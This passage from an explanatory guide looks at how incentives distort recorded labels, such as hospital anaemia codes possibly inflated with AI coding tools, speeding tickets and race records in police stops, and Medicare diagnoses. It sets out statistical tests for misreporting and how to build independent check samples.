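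An audit in the same brief is better evidence. One insurer examined a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded D62 had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the coded cases met established clinical criteria, so the misreporting rate was above 80%, about twice that of the invented Hospital A. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients both had the code and met the criteria. However, the insurer chose this system because it was one of the largest outliers in the country, so the figure can't be applied to other hospitals. The insurer also had the opposite stake to the hospital.

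The evidence that AI caused the change is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues did not measure which hospitals used which tools. They rely on timing, press releases, and surveys, such as one from 2024 in which 60% of 43 non-profit respondents were testing or using ambient scribes. They also cite research that found hospitals billing for more severe cases between 2012 and 2019, when human coders did the work. In a CNBC interview relayed by Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), the association's own data chief says multiple factors contribute and AI tools are "playing a role".

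The March brief compares what insurers spent with what they would have spent if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed. If there are 100,000 stays and complex ones cost $5,000 more, a rise in the complex share from 37% to 40% adds 3,000 complex stays and $15 million. The result is the same whether the 3,000 patients were sicker, the hospitals had previously missed their conditions, or the codes were false. Only the comparison with treatment can distinguish these explanations, and that comparison is weak for anaemia.

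Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. Hashmi allowed that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-enabled exaggeration was more likely. In the two-hospital example, Hospital A produces 154 more codes per 1,000 patients than Hospital B. Of these, 104 are false and 50 are correct codes for patients whose condition B would have missed. An insurer that treated B as the standard would count all 154 as exaggeration.

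Hospitals respond by pointing to this possibility and to changes in who comes to hospital. Bot Mutiny quotes a spokesperson for the American Hospital Association who said that the analysis lacked context, that patients are older and more complex, and that AI helps to record their conditions properly. Vendors similarly claim that the tools correct years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026). In a fact sheet published before the $942 million estimate, the hospital association also said that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, leaving sicker patients, and that coding guidelines have changed.

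Some of this is plausible for hospital care as a whole, but it does less to explain a sudden rise in one diagnosis among women giving birth. Their average age is rising too slowly to account for a jump within three years, and most still give birth in hospital. The fact sheet also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. Analysts calculate that index from the payment categories on hospital bills, so exaggerated coding would raise it too, and the increase can't show whether the coding is accurate.

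The insurers have a stake in their estimate, since they pay these bills and a high number strengthens their case for paying less. HealthLeaders, a trade publication for hospital managers, saw the March brief as a sign of how insurers might craft a narrative that favours them. The insurers' stake is a reason to want the hospital-level data and an independent audit, but it doesn't make the transfusion figures wrong. The fact sheet should be scrutinised in the same way.

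The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, has less direct interest in the result. Advisory Board (2026) quotes the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, as saying that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity, meaning the number and severity of the conditions on a bill. The providers' agreement carries some weight because it goes against their public position, although it is second-hand. Pearson also told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025 to support the claim.

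The institute followed this in October with a report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. According to Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, the report concludes that scribes and billing tools are raising costs, and describes one health system that gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains* gives the same figure for a customer of the scribe vendor Suki, very likely the same health system. That customer's gain came partly from higher billing per visit and partly from seeing 18% more patients, so extra revenue of this kind doesn't measure false codes, or even heavier coding.

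The insurers, the vendors and Pearson's working group all seem to accept that hospitals now record more than they used to, but they disagree about how much of what has been added is true. A developer can account for the increase without resolving that disagreement. At the audited hospital system, the share of maternity patients coded D62 rose from about one in 34 to nearly one in four within two years. Pooling those years under a single "anaemia" label would mix two quite different coding practices.

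### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police departments have begun to use similar software. WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number doing so in Michigan. The best-known product is Draft One, which the body-camera manufacturer Axon launched in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with marked gaps where the officer has to supply details. The officer then edits the text and signs the report.

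Because the program works from sound, it can't describe a gesture such as a raised hand unless someone mentions it aloud. An officer who shouts "stop resisting" adds a claim of resistance to the transcript whether or not the person is resisting, and an officer who knows how the software works could narrate with the report in mind. An officer's stake in how the event is described can therefore affect the record while the event is still happening.

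A developer can reconstruct more of this if the original draft is kept. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had moved the text into the report, and that Axon had designed it this way. Nobody could then tell which sentences came from the program and which from the officer. The patrol-wagon report in Van Maanen's fieldwork had also been rewritten, and the file held only the last version. A saved draft would reveal a change like that, but not which version was true, because the officer might be correcting the software's mistake.

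Utah's S.B. 180, passed in 2025, requires police reports created wholly or partly with generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. A dataset builder could use the disclaimer to record whether software helped write a report, but not what the software wrote. California's S.B. 524, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. The report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signature, and the department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The department must also keep a record of who used the program and which recordings went into it.

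California departments should therefore have most of the information required to fill in the provenance columns for these reports: the author, the software, the source recording and the edits. The duty to keep a draft doesn't make it public, so someone assembling a training set would still have to get the department to release it.

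## Testing records for the marks of an incentive

Provenance shows who could have gained from a label, but not whether they acted on that incentive. To find out, a developer has to work out what the records would look like if nobody had a stake in them, and compare that with the actual records. Four tests do this in different ways. Honest behaviour can also produce the pattern each test detects, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but seldom proof.

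### Too many values just below a threshold

Many rules impose a fine or grant a payment depending on which side of a threshold a number falls. Speeds, weights and test results usually vary smoothly across the threshold, so if the records pile up on the favourable side (economists call this bunching) and thin out on the other, someone may have altered them.

Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, looked for the marks of an incentive in speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. The fine rises by about $75 between 9 and 10 miles per hour over the limit. Officers usually have a radar reading before they stop a driver but are free to write a lower speed on the ticket. Econofact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), a summary of the research, reports that over 30% of the patrol's speeding tickets were for exactly 9 over, while fewer than 1% were for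 8 or 10 over.

Drivers could have produced this pile themselves. Someone who knows the fines might set the cruise control to 9 over, just as a factory might really keep its pollution slightly under the legal limit. To rule this out, researchers need to know what speeds the officers would have written if they were never lenient. Researchers usually extrapolate from speeds further from the threshold, but Goncalves and Mello had a better source in the officers, about a third of the total, who wrote fewer than 1% of their tickets at 9 over. If drivers were choosing that speed, these strict officers would have written many tickets at 9 over too. Goncalves and Mello (2018), in an earlier draft of *A Few Bad Apples?*, also found that strict officers wrote as many tickets as lenient ones, and that a driver's characteristics didn't predict which kind of officer they would meet at a given place and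 time. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, add that officers on the same beat and shift differ considerably in how much they bunch tickets at that speed.

The strict officers' tickets also give a rough misreporting rate. If fewer than 1% of stopped drivers were really going 9 over, and more than 30% of tickets give that speed, then over nine in ten of those tickets are false. This assumes that both kinds of officer stop similar drivers, and it doesn't show which tickets are true.

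These errors are more common in white drivers' tickets. According to Econofact, 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Minority drivers were going only about 1 mph faster when officers stopped them, which is too little to explain the gap. Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42% of officers discriminate. A model trained to estimate driving speed from these tickets would therefore underestimate white drivers' speeds more often than minority drivers' speeds.

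Bunching shows that the threshold affected the labels but doesn't reveal the motive. Florida's officers gain no revenue from tickets, because the county collects the fines. The 2018 draft found that they gave discounts partly based on whether a driver was likely to contest the ticket in court, so they may have been saving themselves trouble, being kind, or both.

Rounding can also create a pile. A nurse who rounds blood pressure to the nearest ten will record a lot of 140s, whether or not 140 triggers a payment. A developer can check for this by looking for similar piles at 130 and 150, where nothing depends on the number.

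### A jump when the payment rule changes

Patients don't become sicker on the day an insurer changes what it pays for. If their recorded diagnoses change abruptly around that date, the people writing the labels are probably responding to the new rule. But other things change over time too, so researchers need a comparison group whose rule stayed the same during that period. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group.

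Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sick to be True?*, applied it to American skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients who have just left hospital. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, used to pay these facilities mostly by the minutes of therapy they provided. In October 2019 it switched to a payment model based on the patient's diagnoses, functional ability and need for certain services. Every facility switched at once, so the researchers had no unaffected facilities to compare with and used each patient's hospital bill instead. Patients usually moved from the hospital to the nursing facility within a day or two, so their health had little time to change, and the new model didn't affect what hospitals earned.

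The study covered more than 4.8 million such transfers from 2018 to 2021. The researchers dated the change from October 2018, when Medicare finalised the rule, because facilities began to prepare as soon as they knew about it. After that date, the number of diagnoses on nursing-home bills rose by 0.83 more than the number on hospital bills, which is 7.1% of the earlier average of 11.7. A score of how ill the patient is, based on the same diagnoses, rose by 13.6%. When the researchers left out the year of preparation, the increases were 10.6% and 21.7%.

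The average number of diagnoses on nursing-home bills rose by 2.8, from 11.7 before the announcement to 14.5 after the new payments began. With hospitals as a comparison, the estimated effect of the payment rule over the same interval is only about 1.2. A developer who looked at nursing homes alone would have attributed more than twice that increase to the rule.

The researchers also chose five common chronic conditions in advance, because they thought a facility might leave them off a bill unless it had a reason to include them.

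| Condition | Share of nursing-home bills before the announcement | Estimated increase, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.8% | 2.8 | 12% |
| Chronic lung disease | 22.3% | 3.9 | 18% |
| Diabetes with complications | 10.4% | 5.0 | 48% |
| Obesity | 4.8% | 7.3 | 152% |
| Weight loss | 3.8% | 9.8 | 257% |

Better record-keeping could explain every row of this table. Under the old system, facilities had little reason to write down that a patient was obese or had lost weight. The weight-loss row supports this reading. None of the codes the researchers counted as weight loss was a priority under the new model, although weight loss goes with services that were, such as intravenous feeding. Amaravadi and colleagues think the increase probably reflects real weight loss that facilities had rarely documented. They conclude that they can't distinguish such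 catching up from upcoding, which means recording more or worse diagnoses than the patient has in order to be paid more.

For-profit facilities responded slightly more strongly, with an extra rise of 2.5% in the illness score, or 4% without the year of preparation. That fits upcoding, but a business that watches its revenue closely might also be quicker to claim payments it is entitled to.

Difference-in-differences relies on the two groups having moved in parallel before the change. A formal test found that they had departed from parallel trends in the number of diagnoses, but found no such departure in the other measures. The departure was much smaller than the later effect, but it makes the diagnosis count weaker evidence than the illness score and the five conditions.

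Amaravadi and colleagues warn against comparing nursing-home records of how ill patients are from before and after October 2019, whether or not the new codes are accurate. They recommend using the hospital's records for studies that span the change.

### Mistakes that depend on how the event turned out

Some authors have a reason to misdescribe only the cases that went badly. For example, honest mistakes about a driver's race should be about as common whether or not the officer then finds drugs in the car. If errors are more common after searches that find nothing, the officer may be recording the wrong race deliberately.

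In *Not so black and white*, Luh (2022) tested this on Texas state troopers, who until November 2015 recorded drivers' race using their own judgement. A common check for police bias compares hit rates (the share of searches that find contraband) across racial groups. If searches of Hispanic drivers succeed less often, troopers are probably searching them on weaker grounds. Troopers could defeat this check by recording some of their failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of white drivers.

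Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 25, a hit rate of 25%, and searches 100 white drivers and finds it on 40, a hit rate of 40%. If the trooper records 20 of the Hispanic drivers who had no contraband as white, the hit rates become 25 out of 80, or 31%, and 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the gap almost disappears. Falsifying the record of a successful search would be riskier, because a judge may later see the report.

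Luh had no independent record of the drivers' race and estimated it from their names and addresses. Drivers counted as Hispanic if their surname was at least 90% likely to be Hispanic, based on census data, and either over 75% of the people in their home postal area were Hispanic or their address was in a Spanish-speaking country. In the 48,780 searches of these drivers, troopers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to record the driver as white when the search failed, on a base of 25.7%. There was no such difference for Black drivers, and the difference for Asian drivers was not statistically significant.

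The effect on hit rates was larger than one might expect from 2.3 points. Using the race that troopers recorded, searches succeeded 38.1% of the time for white drivers and 27.7% for Hispanic drivers. With Luh's estimates of race, the figures were 40.2% and 24.7%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to over 15. Much of that increase comes from the mismatches that occurred regardless of what the search found.

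Those mismatches have several possible causes. Hispanic is an ethnicity, so a driver can be both Hispanic and white, and estimates based on surnames are sometimes wrong. Troopers who recorded every Hispanic driver as white would also add to the 25.7% without affecting the 2.3 points. The test detects only misreporting that varies with the outcome, so a small result doesn't show that the labels are mostly honest.

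Honest troopers could also produce the difference. A search that finds drugs may lead to an arrest, more paperwork and more time with the driver, all of which give the trooper a chance to correct a mistake. Luh controlled for the time, county and vehicle, but these don't capture how much the trooper learned about the driver after the search.

In November 2015 a television station, KXAN, reported that troopers were recording Hispanic drivers as white, and the department soon told them to ask drivers for their race. Luh compared the quarter of troopers whose estimated bias against Hispanic drivers was highest to a quarter whose estimated bias was close to zero. After the change, the first group's recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers fell by about 10 points relative to the second group's. When Luh used estimated race for the earlier years, the relative fall was only 3.5 points and was not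 statistically significant. So the records seem to have changed more than the searches did. This confirms that the old labels were distorted, but asking drivers would have removed honest mistakes as well as deliberate mislabeling.

The test is much less reliable for individual authors. In an earlier draft of *Not So Black and White*, Luh (2020) said that over 30% of troopers were misreporting. In the 2022 version, the standard error of a trooper's estimate averages about 50 percentage points, because few troopers searched many Hispanic drivers. A quarter of troopers seem to have misreported successful searches more often than unsuccessful ones, by an average of 28.5 points, but this difference is probably mostly noise. On the *Research* page, Luh now emphasises the effect of the reform, crediting it with reducing misreporting.

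### A condition without its usual consequences

People with heart failure die sooner and need more care than similar people without it, but a false heart-failure code has no such effect on someone with a healthy heart. So if a hospital's patients with the code do almost as well as those without it, many of the codes may be false. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to estimate the misreporting rate.

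Their approach is designed to avoid blaming the people who write the records for real change. An insurer might have fewer diabetic members because it helped them lose weight, or more because it attracts sicker people. In either case, members with diabetes still have its consequences, so the diagnosis remains linked to them, but false codes weaken that link.

Let Y* be the patient's true state and Y the recorded label, each equal to 1 or 0. W is a consequence of the condition, such as the cost of care or death within a year, and C is the patient's background, such as age and earlier illnesses. The aim is to find the misreporting rate for one author, P(Y* = 0 | Y = 1). This requires a second, clean dataset in which the labels are true, perhaps from a time or place where nobody had a reason to misreport. It also requires these assumptions:

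- **No missed cases.** The author records the condition in everyone who has it. Zapzalka and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the author gains nothing by hiding a condition that pays.
- **Labels without effects.** The author may change the label, or may change the patient's true state or its causes, but a false label does nothing to W.
- **Random choice of false cases.** Among patients without the condition, which ones get a false code is a matter of chance.
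- **Comparable patients.** Among people with the same background, those with and without the condition would have had the same outcomes on average if their states had been the same. In other words, C includes everything that affects both the condition and W.
- **Overlap and consistency.** Every kind of background includes people with and without the condition, and with and without the label. The outcome observed for a person is the one that their actual state produces.
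- **Equal effects.** For people with the same background, the condition changes W by the same average amount in the author's data as in the clean data, and the average effect used as the divisor below is not zero.

Now take the author's patients with background c. Let m(c) be their average W without the condition, and g(c) the amount that the condition adds. Patients without the code don't have the condition, because the author misses nobody, so they average m(c). Among the patients with the code, a share p(c) don't have the condition and also average m(c). The others average m(c) + g(c). The average for everyone with the code is therefore

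p(c) · m(c) + (1 − p(c)) · (m(c) + g(c)) = m(c) + (1 − p(c)) · g(c)

Subtracting m(c) gives the apparent effect of the code, (1 − p(c)) · g(c). This falls short of the true effect by p(c) · g(c).

We then average this shortfall over all coded patients, whatever their background. The average true effect, calculated from the clean data, is τ′, and the average apparent effect in the author's data is τ. The average shortfall, τ′ − τ, comes entirely from the falsely coded patients. It equals the misreporting rate (their share of all coded patients) multiplied by the average effect the condition would have had on them.

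Nobody knows which patients these are. But the author chose them at random from the people without the condition, and the uncoded patients are the rest of that group. So both sets of patients have the same mix of backgrounds, and the average effect the condition would have on the uncoded patients, δ′, can stand in for the missing number. Dividing by it gives

misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

To calculate this, a developer trains one model on the author's data and another on the clean data, each predicting W from C and the label. For every coded patient, the developer switches the label from 0 to 1 in each model and records the change in the prediction. The average change is τ in the first model and τ′ in the second. The average change for uncoded patients in the second model is δ′.

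Suppose the condition adds $8,000 to the cost of a patient's care at Hospital A, whatever their background, so τ′ and δ′ are both $8,000. Of the 310 coded patients, 190 have the condition, and their extra costs raise the group's average by 190/310 × $8,000, or about $4,903. Of the 690 uncoded patients, 10 have it, which raises that group's average by about $116. The apparent effect of the code is the difference, about $4,790. The estimated misreporting rate is (8,000 − 4,790)/8,000, or 40%, and the true rate is 39%.

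The small gap comes from the assumption that A misses nobody. When the effect is the same for everyone, the estimate equals the true misreporting rate plus the share of uncoded patients who have the condition. At A, that share is 10 out of 690, or 1.4%. The formula counts carelessness in looking for a condition as misreporting, so the error is larger at Hospital B, which misses 60 of its 200 cases. B's apparent effect is about $6,610, which gives an estimate of 17%, but only 10% of B's codes are false.

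Zapzalka and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance grows rapidly as δ′ approaches zero, and they recommend using the consequence that the condition affects most. For example, an error of $400 in A's apparent effect would change the estimate by 5 percentage points. If the condition added only $1,000 to the cost of care, the same error would change the estimate by 40 points.

### Private insurers in Medicare

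Zapzalka and colleagues first tried the method on a simulation of loan applicants, some of whom had found work while others only said they had. They took the applicants' backgrounds from a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers and set the true misreporting rate at 20%. The estimates stayed close to 20% however many applicants had found work. A rival method that compared how often people reported having a job became less accurate as more of them actually got one. Software that searches for unusual records also failed, since an invented job can look ordinary. But the simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so it can't show how often they hold in practice.

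They then turned to Medicare Advantage. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program's private insurers can increase their payments from the government by hiring contractors to search members' charts for more diagnosis codes. Estimates of what upcoding costs the government vary widely. Zapzalka and colleagues cite one of $50 billion, while *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier one of over $12 billion a year. The insurers reply that their members have more diagnoses because their screening and home visits find illnesses that would otherwise go unrecorded.

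Zapzalka and colleagues took their clean data from traditional Medicare, in which the government covers people directly, and their insurers' data from people who had just switched from it to a private plan. The switchers' earlier diagnoses, which formed part of C, predated any influence by the private insurer. The consequence W was death during the first year in the new plan. The researchers considered only conditions that at least 1% of the switchers had and that raised the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points.

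The researchers had no true misreporting rates to check their estimates against, so they included two conditions that don't affect payment, for which insurers have no reason to invent codes. The estimates for both were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For two conditions that do affect payment, one of them malnutrition, the estimates were significantly above zero. When they looked at five insurers separately, using one condition that affects payment, two had rates significantly above zero. Two simpler methods failed the check on conditions that don't affect payment. One gave high misreporting rates for everything, and the other gave negative rates.

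This is good evidence that paid diagnoses have weaker consequences in private plans, but it is less clear that false codes are the reason. The insurers say they look harder for illness. If so, they probably find milder cases, and they have a reason to look only for the conditions that pay. Mild malnutrition kills fewer people than severe malnutrition, so such screening would also produce a positive estimate for paid conditions and zero for unpaid ones. Better treatment of the paid conditions would do the same by making them less deadly.

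The clean data is also open to some doubt. The nursing-home bills that changed so much after 2018 came from traditional Medicare, where some providers evidently respond to payments for diagnoses. False or missing codes in that data would make the expected effect τ′ too small, which would tend to make the private insurers look more honest than they are.

The government has meanwhile acted without waiting for a misreporting rate. Kaur and colleagues report that in 2024 it dropped malnutrition and angina from the payment formula to make the formula less sensitive to heavy coding. It also gave diabetes the same weight with and without complications. Removing a diagnosis removes the incentive to exaggerate it, but also loses any genuine information it carried. Kaur and colleagues show that dropping the diagnoses that insurers can most easily inflate is generally not the best policy, because those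 diagnoses may still predict costs well.

### Ranking authors without measuring the rate

Chang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later paper, addressed an easier problem. They wanted to help auditors decide which insurers to examine first, and their method doesn't need a clean dataset.

They suppose that each insurer p chooses the share of members d to whom it gives a diagnosis, so as to maximise

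R(d) − λₚ · c(d − dₚ*)

Here R(d) is the payment, dₚ* is the true share and c is the cost of departing from it, including the risk of a penalty. The number λₚ measures how strongly that cost deters this insurer, so an insurer with a low λₚ is more willing to exaggerate. All insurers face the same R and c. The payment rises with d at a rate that never increases, while each further step away from the true share costs more than the last.

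The observed share isn't enough to determine λₚ, because dₚ* is unknown. An insurer that reports a lot of diabetes may be exaggerating freely or may have many diabetic members. Chang and colleagues prove that without further assumptions the data give only a lower bound on λₚ, and that ranking insurers by this bound can put them in the wrong order. In their example, one insurer has a λ of 10, a true rate of 5% and a reported rate of 10%, which gives a bound of 5. Another has a λ of 30, a true rate of 12% and a reported rate of about 14%, which gives a bound of 3.66. The second insurer is more honest but looks worse because its members are sicker.

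Their solution is to compare what different insurers would report for the same people. A model learns to predict the diagnosis from a member's characteristics and the identity of the insurer. The researchers then switch the insurer while keeping the members fixed, and the insurer for which the model predicts more diagnoses has the lower λ. This works only if the recorded characteristics account for all the real differences between insurers' members, and if each insurer has some chance of covering every kind of member. In simulations, the method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than the alternatives. In real Medicare claims, its rankings were correlated with the prevalence of for-profit healthcare providers, which many researchers suspect of encouraging upcoding. This correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't test the rankings against true diagnoses.

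In the two-hospital example, this method would correctly rank A as more willing to exaggerate than B, because A codes 31% of its patients and B codes 15.6% of similar ones. But it would also rank A above B if A had coded exactly the 200 patients who have the condition, since 20% is still more than 15.6%. The ranking treats any coding above other hospitals' rates as exaggeration, so an auditor who followed it might start with the most accurate hospital. Zapzalka and colleagues' method would correctly give A a misreporting rate of zero in this second case.

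### What breaks the fourth test

That advantage depends on the assumptions, some of which are likely to fail in ordinary hospitals. For example, a false diagnosis may lead doctors to order scans, prescribe drugs or arrange follow-up visits for a healthy patient, whose costs then rise as if the condition were real. The next table shows how changing one thing in the example at a time affects the estimate for Hospital A.

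| Situation | Apparent effect of A's code | Estimated misreporting rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4,790 | 40% | 39% |
| Each false code leads to $2,000 of needless care | $5,560 | 30% | 39% |
| Each false code leads to $8,000 of needless care | $7,880 | 1% | 39% |
| The 120 extra codes are true but mild cases, which cost $1,000 each | $5,170 | 35% | 0% |
| The developer treats B's codes as clean data | $4,790 | 28% | 39% |

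If A treats every falsely coded patient as fully as the others, its false codes are almost undetectable. Mild cases cause the opposite error by making a hospital with no false codes appear to have invented a third of its codes. In the last row, B's missed and false codes reduce the expected effect from $8,000 to about $6,610, which makes A look better than it is.

A's choice of doubtful cases is also a problem. The method assumes that false codes are assigned at random among patients without the condition, but coders are more likely to stretch a definition for someone who nearly meets it. Such patients probably cost more than others without the condition, even if nobody treats them for it. Unless C accounts for that difference, their costs will hide some of the false codes, much as needless treatment does.

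How a developer measures W can create a similar problem. If "cost" means what the insurer paid, a false code at A raises it immediately. The developer should measure the resources the hospital used, or choose a consequence that neither the bill nor the treatment can easily produce. Death is better than cost in this respect, but the condition must be deadly enough to give a precise estimate. For a milder condition, a later laboratory result might work, provided the test wasn't given only to patients the hospital had already coded.

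## Building an independent check sample

The results of all four tests could have an honest explanation, which a developer can often rule out only by finding out what was true in some of the cases. A check sample is a small set of cases for which the developer learns the true state from a source that doesn't share the label author's stake. Checking a chart takes far more work than copying a code from a bill, so a developer might have 200 checked charts and 10,000 recorded labels.

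A second opinion isn't automatically independent. Suppose Hospital A's senior coder reviews the other coders' work and finds all 10 missed cases in every 1,000 patients, but rejects only half of the 120 false codes. This check would put the true rate at 26%, and reviewing more charts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Someone from outside the hospital has no reason to favour the paid code, but may have only the note that A's staff wrote. So the developer should ask who gains from the checker's answer, who produced the evidence, and who decided whether there would be any evidence for the case.

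### Laboratory results, video, second readers and later outcomes

A laboratory result is often the best check for a disease with a measurable sign, but it is available only for patients who were tested. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, point out that the tests a hospital performs depend heavily on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures.

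UK Biobank, a large British research project, avoided this problem by testing every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered the test. *The Label Is Not the Disease*, a study of late recognition, used those results for 186,449 people. Many people with abnormal results had no record of a diagnosis or treatment: 19% for diabetes, 32% for kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer cases than models trained on measurements.

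A developer who checked the diabetes codes only against tests that doctors had ordered would have concluded that almost nobody was missing. Among participants whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 99% of those tested in the previous year already had a diabetes record, compared with 39% of those not tested in that year.

A single measurement can also mislead. When UK Biobank later retested 452 people who had been in the anaemic range but remained undiagnosed, only 26% were still in that range. The people retested were probably the milder cases, but the developer should ask for two measurements when a condition comes and goes.

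Video can settle some disputes about a police report, such as whether a suspect kicked an officer before or after entering the patrol wagon. However, the officer often decides when to switch the camera on, and a chest-mounted camera may not show what the officer's hands are doing. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Axon employees, describes chaotic scenes, poor picture quality and noisy sound in such footage. The paper's software for describing the footage uses only one frame per second, so it could miss a quick blow.

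Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which people who wrote reports without reviewing the footage were almost four times as likely to make at least one factual error. That is a good reason to let officers watch the video first. But an officer who has watched it knows which claims the video would contradict, so agreement between the report and the video is weaker evidence that the rest of the report is true. The provenance record should include whether the officer watched the footage before writing.

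A second reader is the most flexible check, and the only one available when the target is a judgement under a rule. The reader shouldn't see the recorded label, the payment or any outcome that the developer plans to study. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, checked a language model's labels for whether LinkedIn job adverts offered remote work. A person's decisions tracked pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salary, although Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive. Hiding information takes some care, because deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence about remote work from 6–12% of the adverts.

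Hiding the code from the reader doesn't help if the note is slanted. If A's doctors answer a query by writing the paid diagnosis into the notes, even an honest outside reader will confirm the code. The reader also needs the laboratory results, nursing charts and prescriptions, and preferably the version of the note from before the query.

Readers also make mistakes, and these matter most where true cases are rare. Suppose a reader wrongly finds the condition in 2% of healthy patients. Among 100 uncoded charts at A, the reader would report about two false missed cases and only one or two real ones. So it's worth having two people read every uncoded chart that seems to contain a missed case, and settling disagreements by a written rule, or by a test if one exists.

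Later outcomes, such as a diagnosis the following year or a company's restatement of its accounts, can reveal what nobody recorded at the time. But a later diagnosis depends on the same doctors and coders as an earlier one. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, the anaemia model that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst of four at finding people whose haemoglobin was already low, because it had learned which patients doctors would diagnose. Death is harder to misrecord, but it has many causes, and successful treatment prevents some of the deaths that would have confirmed a diagnosis.

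### Drawing the sample by author and by recorded label

The developer should sample each author's codes separately, because 71% of the two hospitals' combined codes are true, which matches neither hospital A (61%) nor hospital B (90%).

Within each hospital, the developer should sample coded and uncoded patients separately. Suppose the developer picks 100 of each at random from A. On average, about 61 of the coded patients have the condition, but only one or two of the uncoded patients do. The developer then has to weight these results, because coded patients make up half of the sample but only 31% of A's patients:

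0.31 × 61% + 0.69 × 1.4% ≈ 20%

Without the weights, about 31% of the checked patients have the condition. This matches A's coded rate by coincidence, so a careless developer could conclude that the codes were accurate.

This sample measures false codes fairly well, since the 61% will usually be within 10 points of the truth. It measures missed cases poorly. There is a 23% chance that the 100 uncoded charts contain no missed case at all, which would make A look as if it missed nobody. There is also an 18% chance that they contain three or more, which would suggest that A misses at least 21 patients in every 1,000, when it really misses 10. If the developer checked 1,000 uncoded charts from several years, they would expect to find 14 or 15 missed cases, and the count would usually fall between 7 and 22. Even that is a rough estimate. (The same counts, taken for each hospital, are the raw material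 for estimating its error matrix.)

The developer can find missed cases with fewer chart reviews by concentrating on charts where they are likely. Suppose 90 of A's 690 uncoded patients take a drug for the condition or have an abnormal result, and 8 of the 10 missed cases are among them. If the developer checks 50 of these charts and 50 of the other 600, they will find four or five missed cases on average. Each chart checked in the first group represents 1.8 patients and each in the second represents 12, so a single missed case found in the second group has a large effect on the estimate. In Farahat's audit, one reading could represent 300 records.

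Leaving uncoded charts out of the check sample can hide errors that bias later estimates, even though the paid codes are the suspicious ones. In Farahat's study, a language model labelled 35,618 job adverts and hardly ever called an on-site job remote. A check of only the adverts it had flagged as remote would have found its labels very precise, but the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs that it caught. This was because the model caught short adverts that mentioned remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long adverts tend to be for better-paid jobs. Using the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than on-site jobs. After an audit of both flagged and unflagged adverts, the estimate was about 15%.

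Nobody had a stake in those labels. At a hospital, the payment could make the missed cases unusual in a similar way, if staff look hard for the condition only in patients for whom the code would bring in more money. The developer can test this by also dividing the sample according to whether the code affected the payment. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, studied 1,565 admissions to an American hospital with D62, the anaemia code, as a secondary diagnosis. When they removed the code and recalculated the payment category, it changed in only 8.6% of cases. A random sample of 100 D62 charts from that hospital would contain about nine such cases, too few to show whether false codes are more common among them.

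### When only tested patients have labels

Hospital records include charts for uncoded patients, which someone can check. But with selective labels, the evidence is missing for untested patients, and a model can do well on the tested patients while ranking the untested ones backwards.

In an invented example, an emergency department sees 1,000 patients with abnormal electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and 1,000 with normal ones. In the abnormal group, 250 patients have a blocked artery, and doctors test 80% of those with a blockage and 80% of those without. In the normal group, only 50 have a blockage. Doctors pick up most of these from symptoms and blood tests, so they test 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 patients without a blockage.

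| ECG | Tested patients with a blockage | Untested patients with a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 200 of 800 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Normal | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |

A model given only the ECG and trained only on tested patients will predict higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. This is correct for the tested patients, because doctors who tested someone with a normal ECG had some other reason to worry, but it is badly wrong for the untested patients. The error occurs even though all the test results are accurate and the doctors did nothing improper.

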